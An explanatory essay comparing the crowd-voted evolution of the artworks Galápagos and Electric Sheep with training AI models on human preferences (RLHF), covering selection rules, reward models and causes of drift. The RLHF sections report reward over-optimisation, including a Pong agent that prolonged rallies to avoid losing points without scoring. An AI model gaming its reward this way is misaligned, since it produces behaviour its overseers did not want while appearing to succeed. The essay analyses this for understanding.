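# Crowd-Voted Evolution in Electric Sheep and Galápagos as a Model for Training on Human Preferences

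## What do crowd-voted evolution and training on human preferences have in common?

Galápagos and Electric Sheep are two computer artworks of the late 1990s in which the public decided which computer-generated animations survived and bred. AI companies now collect similar judgements in large numbers by asking people which of two answers from a model they prefer, then train the model on those preferences. Both practices turn many people's taste into a score and use a machine to optimize for that score. Neither artist built the work with AI training in mind, so the parallel is an inference from how the two practices operate.

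Galápagos (1997) is an installation by Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher and artist. Twelve computers, with their screens arranged in an arc, each simulate and display one abstract animated creature. Visitors choose the creatures they find most interesting by standing on sensors in front of the screens. The chosen creatures survive and have offspring, which replace the creatures that weren't chosen (Sims, 1997, *Galápagos*). The InterCommunication Center in Tokyo showed the piece from 1997 to 2000, and the DeCordova Museum in Lincoln, Massachusetts, exhibited it in 1999.

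Scott Draves, a software artist, released the screensaver Electric Sheep in 1999. When a computer sits idle, its screen goes black and then shows a series of abstract animations called "sheep", each about four seconds long (Draves, *Electric Sheep*). Meanwhile, the computer helps to draw new sheep by rendering single frames, which a server joins into finished sheep for other computers to download. Draves (2002), in an artist's statement also titled *Electric Sheep*, traces the idea to SETI@home, which borrowed idle computers to search for aliens. The sheep alive on the server at one time make up the flock, and viewers' votes influence which of them mate and survive. In *Dreams in High Fidelity*, a gallery work made with the same system, Draves counts 30,000 computers and people behind it.

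### The evolutionary cycle

Electric Sheep and Galápagos both repeat a cycle of variation, selection and inheritance. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes this cycle in terms taken from biology. The genotype is the coded description of an individual, which is DNA in an animal and a list of numbers or program code in a simulation. The phenotype is what that description produces, here an image or an animation. Fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce, which a simulation represents as a score. The fittest individuals pass on copies of their genotypes with random changes, and the next round selects among the results.

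In an example from the 1991 paper, twenty-one numbers, or genes, govern how fast each segment of a simulated plant grows, when it buds and in which direction. The program scales every gene to lie between 0 and 1. To make a child, it copies each gene $g_i$ from the parent, but with probability $m$ it adds a random amount $u$ between $-d$ and $d$, so that $g_i' = g_i + u$. Sims found $m = 0.2$ and $d = 0.4$ useful, far above the rates in nature; at that setting about four of the twenty-one genes change in each child. With two parents, the usual method takes each gene from one or the other with equal chance. A person then looks at the grown plants and picks the ones to breed from.

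Selection acts on phenotypes, while mutation acts on genotypes. The person choosing sees only the plants, creatures or sheep, and doesn't need to know how each number in the genotype affects them.

### Why artists turned to crowds

In engineering, the fitness score usually comes from a formula. A circuit designer can state in advance what counts as better, and the computer can then run unattended for thousands of generations. Galanter (2009) argues in *Truth to Process* that artists cannot do this because past formulas for beauty have had little success. The usual solution is interactive evolution, in which the artist acts as the judge.

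According to *Evolving Line Drawings* (1993), the great attraction of interactive evolution is that users don't have to state their criteria, or even understand them, as long as they can apply them. For example, most people can recognise a face much better than they can describe one. The paper describes a system by Caldwell and Johnston in which a crime victim rates computer-assembled faces for likeness to a suspect, and the program breeds new faces from the ratings.

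A human judge is slow, though. Galanter writes of a "fitness bottleneck": the computer produces candidates faster than the artist can look at them, usually by orders of magnitude. Fatigue and boredom also make the artist inconsistent, so that slowing down and pressing on does not rescue the scores. Interactive systems therefore end up with small populations and few generations. In the 1991 work Sims used 20 to 40 individuals at a time and bred from only one or two, where ordinary genetic algorithms use 100 to 1,000 or more. (The limits of the interface were only part of the reason. Where taste decides there is no single best answer to find, Sims argued, and many of the lesser peaks are interesting too.)

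Spreading the work over many judges reduces fatigue. Sims did this in a 1993 installation that bred still images on sixteen screens, again with sensors on the floor. Sims (1993) points out in *Genetic Images* that five choices in a row pick out one of more than a million paths ($16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$), so a few choices provide a good deal of information. The computer also saved images that viewers had chosen several times. Visitors could start from the favourites of earlier days, so people who never met could work on the same population.

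*WebAL Comes of Age*, a survey of artificial life on the web by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, places International Interactive Genetic Art, a 1994 project by Michael Witbrock and Scott Neal Reilly, among the earliest examples. Visitors rated each image, and the average rating served as its fitness. The project and its successor, which John Mount developed, both drew tens of thousands of users. On its original server, the successor ran for nearly 4,000 generations of 10 images each and received over 115,000 page views. That is about 29 page views per generation, so even with this many users, a typical image probably received a few dozen ratings at most.

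Galápagos followed in 1997 and Electric Sheep in 1999. Electric Sheep drew on earlier work, and the reference list of Draves's *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (2005) includes both Sims's 1991 paper and a later version of the International Genetic Art site. Taylor and colleagues call Sims's two installations important precursors of Picbreeder, a later website where people bred pictures from one another's results. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) explains that user fatigue had cut short the runs of earlier, mostly single-user tools, and that Picbreeder got round this by sharing the work among many users.

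Galanter grants that crowds widen the bottleneck somewhat, but doubts that they make better art, because he thinks polling leads to mediocrity. The worry is reasonable but has very little support. His evidence is the work of Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, who painted pictures to match the results of opinion polls and were partly joking.

### How models learn from human preferences

Galanter mentions another way around the bottleneck, in which researchers asked people to score only part of a population and had a computer extend those scores to the rest based on how similar the candidates were. Training on human preferences looks like a much more ambitious version of that idea, though Galanter was writing about art and didn't make the connection.

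The modern method began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and adjusts to earn more. The researchers had much the same two problems as the artists. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule for calculating the reward, although people recognise good behaviour when they see it. And a person cannot score everything the program does, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second program, a reward model, to predict what the person would prefer.

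A simulated robot or game player acts, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, rates them equally good, or says the two can't be compared. The system then adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. The robot or player trains to earn higher scores, which take little computation, and its new behaviour supplies the clips for later comparisons.

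People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The method did less well on Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned something in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

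Christiano and colleagues list two interactive evolution projects, Picbreeder and one that bred Super Mario players, among earlier attempts to optimise from human preferences outside reinforcement learning. This is one line in a survey of related work, and they cite neither Sims nor Draves, so it shows that the two approaches are similar but not that one developed from the other.

Language models later made the method famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, gives the basic recipe in three steps:

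1. Developers train a language model on example answers until it can follow a user's questions.
2. They collect preference data, typically by showing people two answers to the same question and recording the choice, and train a reward model on it.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

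The last step usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. In practice, companies rarely go through the recipe just once, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026); they keep renewing both the preference data and the reward models. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers. AI models now supply some of the judgements in place of people, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest models. RLHF is also one of several stages of training, alongside practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

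Among systems trained on human preferences, image generators are the most similar to the artworks. Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each request, and Lambert says such companies train their models on records of which pictures people select. A person picking one of four pictures on a screen is doing much the same thing as a visitor to Genetic Images.

### Matching the parts

None of these authors sets the two systems side by side in full. The pairing below is an inference from their descriptions.

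| Part | Galápagos and Electric Sheep | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Voter: a museum visitor or screensaver user | Annotator: a paid worker, or a user of the product |
| Thing judged | Candidate: an animated form | Output: a model's answer or image |
| Score | Fitness | Reward |
| Change | Breeding: the survivors' genotypes recombine and mutate | Weight update: high-scoring outputs become more likely |

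Breeding and weight updates are the least similar pair. In breeding, the computer makes random mutations and people weed out the bad ones, but a training algorithm calculates which weights to change, and in which direction, to raise the reward. Breeding also produces a population of animations, each with its own genotype, whereas RLHF changes a single model that generates every answer.

The most important difference is which outputs get scored. In the artworks, people choose among animations they have seen. A new animation is a random guess, but it has to appear on a screen before anybody can favour it. A reward model is built to score outputs that nobody has seen, which made up more than 99% of the program's behaviour in the 2017 experiments. This reduces the amount of human feedback needed, but it makes the result depend on the reward model's guesses about unfamiliar cases.

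Those guesses can go badly wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the program moved on to behaviour that the reward model had never learned to judge. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on and on. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program trains. Galápagos works that way by design, since visitors judge every generation. Companies that keep renewing their preference data have moved somewhat closer to this, although between renewals their models still train on scores that no person gave.

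### Three causes of drift

A score made from people's choices can come apart from what people want, and it can do so for three unrelated reasons.

In both processes, the people whose preferences guide the result can change. The same voters may come to prefer different things (taste drift), or different people may vote (electorate change). Electorate change can move the result even if nobody's taste has shifted. Galápagos had one public in Tokyo and another in Massachusetts, and they may well have bred different creatures. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that stay fixed, while human preferences "constantly drift". Labelling many examples in a row may be enough to shift an annotator's preferences, a problem similar to the fatigue that troubled the artists.

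Over-optimisation can happen without any change in the people involved. Training pushes the score so high that it no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure, as with the endless rallies in Pong. Lambert treats the reward as at best a stand-in for what people want, so the danger is present in every run and grows the more developers optimise for it.

Gaming means voting to change the result rather than to report a sincere judgement, or designing a candidate to win votes without earning that judgement. Someone might vote repeatedly for a sheep they designed, or build an animation to catch hurried voters' attention in its first half-second.

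All three can produce a winner that people do not much like, but they call for different checks. Asking the same people about the same old candidates a year later would reveal taste drift, and comparing newcomers with long-standing voters would reveal a change of electorate. If people like a model's newest outputs less while the reward keeps rising, over-optimisation is the likely cause. Gaming is harder to detect this way, because an insincere voter can also answer the follow-up questions insincerely. Fresh votes help against changing tastes, and against over-optimisation if they cover the new outputs, but they also give anyone gaming the system another chance to vote.

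## How did visitors choose what survived in Galápagos?

In its *Decordova Exhibit* (1999), the DeCordova Museum instructed Galápagos visitors to step on the floor sensor in front of the "most intriguing or aesthetically satisfying" of the twelve creatures, then stand back while the other eleven faded away. Fifield's *Art by Natural Selection* (1997) describes how small bubbles then spread from the surviving creature to the blank screens, and a new creature grew from each one. Some looked almost the same as their parent, while others clearly differed in colour, shape or movement. The parent stayed on its own screen, so visitors could compare it with its offspring before choosing again.

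The first creatures were very simple, and more complex ones appeared over the generations, sometimes quickly. In *Taking Over the Joystick of Natural Selection*, a New York Times report, Unger (1999) describes picking a creature for its organic look, although it was not the most complex one on show. After a few rounds, creatures something like jellyfish had replaced the mechanical-looking contraptions.

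A footstep didn't show whether a visitor found a creature "intriguing" or "satisfying". Visitors also couldn't vote against a creature and could remove it only by choosing others, though the museum openly told them that the organisms existed for them "to breed or eliminate". Nick Capasso, the exhibition's curator, saw a dark side to this. Unger quotes him as saying that Galápagos "is as much about eugenics as genetics".

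### How the offspring differed from their parents

Each creature grew from a mathematical equation, its genotype. In *Interactive evolution of equations for procedural models* (1993), Sims explains how earlier programs of this kind altered equations. A mutation could change a number by a random amount or swap one function for another, so that the absolute value of $X$ became the cosine of $X$. It could also wrap a new function around an existing piece, turning $X$ into $0.3X$. To combine two parents, the program replaced a random piece of one equation with a random piece of the other. These genotypes could keep growing, unlike those of the simulated plants, which had twenty-one fixed genes.

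Two details of those programs affect how much credit the voters deserve. Sims set the mutation rates so that an equation was slightly more likely to shrink than to grow, so if equations still got longer, it should be because people preferred the results. The programs also estimated how long each new picture would take to compute and discarded the slow ones before anybody saw them, so people chose only from the pictures that remained. Sims doesn't say in his description of Galápagos whether it kept either feature.

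### The survival rule

Every creature that anyone chose survived. If $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n$ are the sets of creatures that $n$ visitors choose in one round, the survivors are all the creatures that appear in at least one set:

$$S = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n$$

With $s$ survivors, $12 - s$ screens remain for offspring.

| Creatures chosen | Screens left for offspring |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
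| 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 |

Under this rule, visitors could not outvote one another. A creature survived if even one person chose it, and the museum's instructions mention no bonus for a creature that two people wanted. One person could also choose several creatures, as Unger did by stepping on a few footpads in quick succession.

However, every survivor takes up one of the twelve screens, leaving fewer for offspring. The DeCordova Museum warned that progress might be slower if visitors chose too many creatures at once, and advised that no more than three people select at the same time. If each of the three picks one creature, at least nine screens change. If twelve people stood on the twelve sensors, evolution would stop because no creature would be replaced. Milder disagreement slows it too. Six people choosing at random would pick about five different creatures on average, because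 $12 \times (1 - (11/12)^6) \approx 4.9$, leaving about seven screens for offspring.

Three parents is close to the one or two that Sims bred from when working alone. Galápagos could therefore draw on hundreds of people over a week, but only a few at a time. Taking turns keeps any one judge from getting tired, but it doesn't increase the number of candidates that people can judge in a round.

Visitors who disagree can each keep a favourite. Suppose Maria likes spiky creatures, Tom likes soft ones and Ken likes anything fast, and in the first round they stand on three different sensors. Their three favourites survive, and nine offspring fill the other screens, some mixing features of two parents.

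In the second round, Maria and Tom both choose a newcomer with spikes on a soft body, while Ken stays with the original fast creature. These two creatures survive and ten offspring appear. Maria's first spiky creature and Tom's first soft one are gone, even if each was still its supporter's second choice. Ken's favourite has survived twice with one vote out of three, where a majority vote would have removed it, and it will be a parent of the next generation alongside Maria and Tom's choice. But a minority favourite survives only while someone keeps voting for it, so if Ken leaves, the fast creature will vanish at the next choice unless somebody else steps on its sensor.

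### Going back and starting over

Two more sensors stood to one side of the installation. "Previous" brought back creatures from past generations, so visitors could recover ones they regretted losing. "Start Over" began a new evolution from simple, randomly generated creatures.

With these sensors, a single visitor could abandon a line of creatures that many others had helped to breed, or bring back one that others had rejected. The DeCordova Museum fairly described the exhibition as a whole when it told visitors that no one player could determine the ultimate nature of the artwork, but a visitor alone in the room made every choice and could also wipe out the population. Galápagos was therefore probably a long series of separate evolutions, many of them perhaps only minutes long, rather than one population that evolved for three years.

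Genetic Images, the 1993 installation, retained more of its visitors' past choices than Galápagos because it stored pictures that were chosen repeatedly. Visitors could resume from these favourites and, according to Sims, combine the best results of different evolutions into one picture. In *Breeding Aesthetic Objects*, a paper on artists who use artificial evolution, Whitelaw describes the museum's visitors as a collective "selector" and suggests that a longer, shared process might absorb one person's sequence of preferences. The stored favourites made this possible even after a restart. The museum's instructions for Galápagos describe "Previous" but no list of favourites.

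Counting repeated choices comes closer to an ordinary vote than the survival rule does, but it favours pictures that were lucky early. A picture that nobody chose disappeared at once, so only pictures that survived or that someone recalled had further chances to be chosen. One determined visitor could probably also create a favourite by picking the same picture round after round, because a floor sensor cannot distinguish one person choosing five times from five people choosing once.

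### How much a few footsteps can express

Choosing one of the twelve screens in Galápagos five times gives $12^5 = 248{,}832$ possible paths, about a quarter as many as five choices give in Genetic Images, which has sixteen screens.

Information theory measures choices like these in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One pick from sixteen carries at most 4 bits, and one pick from twelve carries at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$. A choice between two responses from a language model carries at most 1 bit. Allowing several picks raises the limit. There are 298 ways to choose one, two or three creatures out of twelve, so such a choice can carry up to about 8.2 bits.

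Those figures are upper limits. If nearly everyone steps in front of the brightest creature, a visitor's choice reveals very little. Siblings may also look so similar that the choice between them is nearly random. Sims reported that users with different tastes usually ended up with quite different results. The choices surely mattered, but we can't tell how much from this observation, because mutations are random and one person with perfectly steady taste could also get quite different results by starting over.

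Genetic Images does offer some numbers on what visitors actually did. During a little under two months at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, they made 204,123 choices and the installation generated 1.5 million pictures, according to Fifield (1994), in *Artificial Creativity*. That is more than 3,000 choices a day, and about 7.3 pictures per choice. When visitors choose one of sixteen pictures, the computer makes fifteen new ones. When they choose two, it makes fourteen, or seven per choice. The totals therefore suggest that people typically chose about two pictures per round, although restarts would shift the estimate a little. (Fifield's own description has sixteen new pictures following each choice. That would have produced almost 3.3 million, so the totals fit the survival rule that Sims describes much better.)

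The totals don't show whether two picks per round came from two visitors with different favourites or from one visitor who wanted to cross two pictures. The 204,123 choices also weren't all independent opinions. Fifield describes the audience as sometimes shy and sometimes argumentative, and quotes Sims's explanation that people aren't used to making such choices in a gallery. Shy visitors may have left the choosing to others, and visitors who argued may have settled some choices among themselves before anyone used the sensors.

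### Footsteps, not viewing time

In the 2009 paper, Galanter writes instead that Galápagos measures an image's fitness by how long an observer looks at it. This appears to be a mistake. Sims describes visitors selecting creatures by standing on sensors, the museum instructed them to do so, and Unger did it in 1999 and described the result. Galanter cites no source for the claim about viewing time. The confusion is understandable because visitors had to stand in front of a screen to vote for what was on it.

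A later installation, Eden, did treat people's presence as a sign of interest. McCormack's *Evolving for the Audience* describes it as a virtual world of sound-making creatures that evolve on large translucent screens, with hidden infrared sensors to detect people nearby. More food grows for the creatures when people linger, and their mutation rates rise when people move about, on the theory that restless visitors haven't found anything to hold their attention. A creature that makes interesting sounds can therefore attract an audience and get more food, without the visitors knowing they have helped it.

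McCormack had good reasons to avoid deliberate choice, which is slow and makes comparing candidates most of the visitor's experience. But lingering is a much vaguer signal. McCormack admits that the evidence linking staying to interest is largely anecdotal, and that people leave for other reasons. In Galápagos, someone could stare at a baffling creature for five minutes and then step on the sensor next to it, and only the step would count. This makes its votes easier to interpret than viewing times would have been, though they don't record the visitor's reasons.

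### The missing record

Galápagos was on display in Tokyo from 1997 to 2000, long enough for tastes or audiences to change. However, no log of visitors' choices or study of how they chose seems to have been published. The Archive of Digital Art's entry for Sims's *Galapagos* lists exhibitions up to 2010 and three publications about the work, but no voting records or visitor studies.

Claims about long-run drift in Galápagos therefore cannot be tested. The published evidence does not show whether visitors in 2000 favoured different creatures from visitors in 1997, or whether any such change came from shifting tastes or from different people visiting. Comparing Tokyo with Massachusetts would also be difficult because the DeCordova Museum showed a new version that ran on PCs, so differences between the creatures might have come from the software or hardware as well as the public.

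A useful log would need to record all twelve creatures on display at each choice, since a vote means little without the alternatives. It would also need the time of each step and every use of "Previous" and "Start Over". To tell changes in visitors' tastes from changes in who was visiting, researchers would need to recognise returning visitors, which floor sensors don't allow. Genetic Images left a fuller record, since Fifield reports that Sims kept all 1.5 million pictures as equations and could recall and examine them. Those pictures show what people saw, but not what they preferred unless the choices were stored with them.

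In the 1993 paper, Sims proposed saving and analysing large numbers of human choices from many evolutions. Sims added that it would be a difficult challenge to build a system that could learn from these choices what makes a result visually successful, then generate new images to match. This looks like a sketch of a reward model and a generator trained to satisfy it, 24 years before Christiano and colleagues trained a program on people's comparisons of video clips. This reading is an inference, and Sims listed the proposal only among ideas for future work. In Galápagos, as Sims describes it, the computers still varied the creatures at random, and only the visitors judged their looks.

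## How did votes decide what survived in Electric Sheep?

A key press in Electric Sheep changed a sheep's chances of living longer and having offspring but guaranteed neither, and it counted alongside the votes of everyone else running the screensaver. In Galápagos, by contrast, one footstep was enough to keep a creature alive for another round. Draves kept rebuilding Electric Sheep, so a rule from 2003 may not have applied in 2012. Draves's *The Interpretation of Dreams* describes how a sheep lived and died as of November 2003.

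### From code to animation

A sheep began as a list of 120 numbers, its genotype. The numbers described several ways of transforming a flat surface, such as rotating, shrinking or shifting it, and how strongly to blend them. The fractal flame algorithm, which Draves created in 1992, turned the list into a picture. It moves billions of dots around according to the transformations, and the picture forms where the dots collect, as Draves explained to Devenot (2012) in *New Ways to Dream Electric Sheep*. One transformation alone does very little (repeated shrinking ends in a dot), so the shapes come from several acting together.

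That picture was the first frame. To animate it, the program rotated every transformation through a full circle, which brought the shape back to where it started and let the sheep play as a loop. Idle computers drew the frames, and the server sent the finished sheep to all active users.

A new sheep was born about every five minutes. In November 2003, 135 computers were drawing frames at a time, so each birth took roughly 11 hours of computer time ($135 \times 5 = 675$ minutes), and a single computer would have produced about two sheep a day. Some of that time was probably spent drawing the transitions that join one sheep to the next.

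Draves had enough disk space to keep about thirty sheep alive on the server, which deleted old ones "without a trace". If a sheep was born every five minutes and the flock stayed at thirty, the average sheep lived about two and a half hours, though this estimate relies on two rounded figures. Popular sheep lived longer than average, so unpopular ones must have had even less time to attract votes.

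The limit of thirty came from Draves's disk quota and seems to have risen later. Linux Today's undated *The Electric Sheep Project* gives the flock size as about 100.

### What the arrow keys did

A viewer pressed the up arrow to vote for the sheep on the screen and the down arrow to vote against it. Viewers could also vote on the server's website. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to reproduce, according to the 2003 paper, and Draves had described much the same process in 2002.

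Galápagos had no equivalent of the down arrow. In the 2012 interview, Draves compared voting in Electric Sheep to Roman justice, with thumbs up for life and thumbs down for death, and said that sheep voted down "disappear and die". A single down vote probably lowered a sheep's score and brought its deletion closer, because the flock would not last long if any one of hundreds of thousands of viewers could delete any sheep.

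Some votes may have arrived after the sheep had died. A typical viewer's computer stored about 100 sheep, but only about thirty were alive on the server. Unless most of those 100 were transitions, viewers often watched sheep that the server had already deleted. Draves doesn't explain what happened to a vote for a dead sheep. The vote couldn't extend the sheep's life, and it probably couldn't help the sheep breed either, since new sheep came from the current flock. Voters on the website didn't have this problem because the site showed living sheep.

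### How two sheep made a third

The server bred new sheep by mutation and crossover, the mixing of two parents' codes. Draves gives no rates for either in 2003. In the 2012 interview he describes crossover as cutting and pasting passages from two parents' equations to make a patchwork. With six numbers instead of 120, parents $(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, a_5, a_6)$ and $(b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4, b_5, b_6)$ might produce the child

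$$(a_1, a_2, b_3, b_4, b_5, a_6)$$

and mutation might then nudge $b_4$ up or down.

Sims's usual method for plants with fixed genes was to choose every gene separately from one parent or the other. Copying whole passages is more likely to keep neighbouring numbers together, and if those numbers describe one transformation, the child inherits it intact. This may be part of the reason why Draves could see a family resemblance, with a colour from one parent and a shape from the other. (The explanation is an inference. Draves credits the flame algorithm's code, which he calls a computer language that evolves.)

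Votes can have a lasting effect only if sheep resemble their parents. If children looked nothing like their parents, viewers could still extend a sheep's life by voting for it, but breeding from it would be no better than drawing new codes at random.

### A vote as a lottery ticket

Draves told Devenot that every vote was "essentially a lottery ticket for reproduction". The simplest reading is that a sheep's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the votes. If sheep $i$ has $v_i$ votes, its chance in one draw is

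$$P_i = \frac{v_i}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}$$

If chances were strictly proportional to votes, three sheep with 6, 3 and 1 votes would have 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of becoming parents. However, Draves's remark is a figure of speech, and the 2003 paper has no formula for choosing parents. Draves wrote in 2005 that votes "form the basis for the fitness function", which allows for other adjustments.

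Crossover needs two parents, which reduces the favourite's advantage. If the server draws two different sheep, the three candidates have about a 92, 78 and 29 percent chance of being a parent, from most to least popular. The favourite has six times as many votes as the least popular sheep but is only about three times as likely to be a parent. The effect would be much smaller in a flock of thirty, because removing the first parent from the draw would usually leave most of the votes in place.

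Votes also lengthened a sheep's life, which gave it more chances to reproduce. Suppose the sheep with six votes lives through twenty births and the sheep with one vote lives through ten. If their chances stay at 60 and 10 percent for each birth, counting only the first parent drawn, the popular sheep can expect $20 \times 0.6 = 12$ children and the unpopular one $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, so six times as many votes leads to twelve times as many children.

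One practical problem with the lottery reading is how to treat votes against a sheep. Suppose one sheep has ten votes for it and eight against, and another has two for and none against. If the server subtracts the votes against from the votes for, the two sheep are equally likely to breed, but if it counts only the votes for, the first is five times as likely to breed as the second. Draves's descriptions don't make clear which method the server used.

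The other is what to do with sheep that have no votes. Every newborn starts with none, so under the formula it cannot breed until somebody votes for it. If the whole flock has no votes, the formula divides by zero and the server cannot choose a parent. A working system needs a fallback, such as giving every sheep one extra ticket. In the example, that would change the chances to 7, 4 and 2 out of 13, or about 54, 31 and 15 percent.

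In 2003, Draves doesn't mention giving old votes less weight than recent ones. Doing so would have made little difference, because the average sheep lived for a few hours and its votes presumably disappeared with it.

Where votes were counted also changed. At the time of the 2003 paper, Draves was working on moving the system to Gnutella, a network on which users' computers exchange files directly. By 2004, according to the artist's statement in SIGGRAPH's *Scott Draves*, Gnutella both carried the animations and calculated which sheep the voters favoured. By the 2012 interview, a server again held a database of every sheep, and users could look up each one's popularity and ancestors.

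### Sheep that owed nothing to votes

In 2003, the server bred some of the new sheep from the flock. It generated the codes of others at random and used rules of thumb to reject malformed ones before viewers saw them. Draves compares this filter to "spontaneous abortion". The random sheep added new material but limited the voters' influence. If one in five new sheep were random, for example, votes would have no effect on how a fifth of them looked. Draves doesn't give the actual proportion.

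People could also design sheep by hand. The 2003 paper doesn't list this among the ordinary sources of new sheep, but by 2005 hand-designed sheep were entering the gene pool. In Boing Boing's *Electric Sheep artificial life screensaver goes super hi-rez* (2009), Draves jokingly called this "Intelligent Design". The best-known editor, Apophysis, displays a sheep's code as triangles that the designer can move. In the 2012 interview, Draves calls it hard to use and unintuitive, though persistent users develop a feel for it.

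A designer could preview a single frame and a rough thumbnail of the motion, then upload the sheep's code for other people's computers to render. The sheep then competed for votes with the rest of the flock and could mate with sheep bred by the server. Users could also download any sheep they liked, alter its code and upload their own version. Draves showed Devenot a sheep with several children that was made by a French designer named Sylvie. The website also listed a designer for evolved sheep, under the punning name "Brood".

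Hand-designed sheep probably started with an advantage. Somebody had previewed each one and judged it worth uploading before the crowd voted, whereas a random sheep had only passed an automatic filter. Draves analysed 11 weeks of operation in 2005 and found human designers so important that he described the system mainly as an amplifier of their creativity.

In 2003, administrators could overrule any number of votes. Anyone with the password could delete a sheep, remove bad frames or block a computer by its internet address. They could also insert a particular code, for instance to resurrect a dead sheep from a saved animation file, which contained its code. Draves explains these powers as a way to keep the flock healthy when a new version brought new bugs, so they may have had little to do with taste. In 2012 he said he had some influence on the flock but mostly left it alone, even though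 he disliked the flashy winners of what the interview calls the "Las Vegas Effect".

Voting could only produce sheep that the genetic code could describe, so programmers also shaped the flock when they changed the code. According to notes on a talk that Draves gave in February 2004, the code became longer in summer 2003 and sheep gained new kinds of symmetry.

### Who voted

Most users never voted. Draves described several levels of involvement to Devenot and put most people at the lowest, where they ran the screensaver, liked what they saw and had probably not read the instructions. Fewer people voted, and fewer still designed sheep or worked on the software. A screensaver also starts when nobody is using the computer, so many sheep must have played with nobody there to vote on them.

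The published figures for participation count several different things, and none of them counts voters.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 650 | Internet addresses that contributed frames in ten days | Draves |
| March 2003 | 4,900 | Internet addresses that downloaded sheep in twelve days | Draves |
| November 2003 | 1,700 | Workers rendering frames within a week | Draves |
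| February 2004 | 350 | Simultaneous users | Draves |
| December 2009 | 60,000 | Computers and people | Boing Boing |
| 2012 | Over 450,000 | Participants | Devenot |

Votes were probably scarce in the early years. At one birth every five minutes, the server produced about 2,000 sheep a week, more than the 1,700 workers in the November 2003 figure. If a tenth of those workers represented a voter, each of the 170 voters would have needed to cast about twelve votes a week for the average sheep to receive one. Totals like 6, 3 and 1 may therefore be too high for 2003, and with totals that small, one viewer could matter a great deal. One extra vote for the least popular sheep in the example would raise its chance from 10 to about 18 percent.

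The project did not try to identify individual users. Several people could share one internet address, so Draves didn't know how many users there were. The website ranked nicknames and addresses by how many frames they had rendered, so people got credit for lending their computers but not for voting.

Which computer people owned also affected whether they could vote from the screensaver. It ran only on Linux from August 1999 until October 2001, when a Mac version came out and quickly doubled the number of users. A Windows version reached beta testing in May 2003. Yet in November 2003, voting by key press on Linux still required a special version of another program, xscreensaver, which Draves says was "not widely (if at all) deployed". Linux users, the project's first, could vote through the website, but most of them probably couldn't vote from the screensaver.

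Mac users had working arrow keys, but they lost their connection to the server after an upgrade to the Linux version and didn't get it back until October 2003. The upgrade's list of new features suggests that it was the one that improved the graphics in summer 2003. If so, the people testing the Windows version may have been almost the only ones who could vote by key press for some weeks or months. A comparison of that summer's sheep with those of the following winter would have to account for different voters as well as a longer genetic code.

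Even without these faults, the voters weren't a cross-section of the public. The system needed a fast, permanent internet connection, which in 2003 meant DSL, cable, or a university or corporate network. The project had also lost some users after a competing site hijacked its domain name in October 2002. Draves recovered the domain after what he describes as a hacking and legal scuffle.

### Killing the whole flock

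Whenever Draves made a major change to the system, he had to kill all the sheep and start again, which he compared to the biblical flood. He called each new flock a "generation", although in most writing on evolution the word means a single round of breeding. In 2012 the project was at generation 244, but only about ten generations had been major flocks, each with thousands of sheep and lasting about a year. Draves had skipped whole ranges of numbers, and many flocks were "stillborn" because new software failed.

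A visitor to Galápagos could press "Start Over" at any time, whereas the people running the server restarted Electric Sheep, ending every family line at once. They probably needed to do this because the genotype changed. A list of 120 numbers cannot easily breed with a longer list, or with one whose numbers mean something different, and by 2012 Draves was describing codes with thousands of parameters. Restarts limited how long votes could build on earlier votes. Still, at the pace of 2003, a year would have had room for about 3,500 consecutive sheep lifetimes of average length.

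Draves kept the genetic codes, which take up only a couple of kilobytes each, but not all of the early animations. He told Devenot that there were new sheep every day and he hadn't been thinking about the historical record.

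## Did voting make the results better?

Voting can make evolved works more popular with the kind of people who vote on them. The clearest evidence comes from DarwinTunes, a website that bred music using listeners' ratings. The evidence for Electric Sheep is weaker. Draves doubted that votes explained most of the good sheep, or that the sheep with the most votes were the best.

### Voters or designers?

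In an early artist's statement in the ISEA Archives, Draves expected more votes to turn randomness into eye candy faster. His view had changed by 2005. After his 11-week study, he called the system an amplifier, in contrast to a traditional genetic algorithm, which optimises a fitness function.

An amplifier spreads a good sheep that somebody designed, along with a family of variations, to thousands of screens, while an optimiser produces sheep that are better than the ones it started with. Either process makes the flock look much better than a random one, so we can't tell from an attractive flock which is at work.

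Suppose random sheep average one vote each, a hand-designed sheep gets ten, and its bred children average six. As more designers upload their work, the flock's average rises, and the list of popular sheep fills up with children bred by the server. But those children are less popular than their hand-designed parent, so the whole improvement came from the designers. If the children averaged twelve votes, breeding and voting would have improved on the designers' work.

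The useful comparison is between bred sheep and their hand-designed ancestors. Even this can mislead, because a sheep often becomes a parent after a lucky run of votes. Its children don't inherit that luck, so they tend to get fewer votes even if they are just as good.

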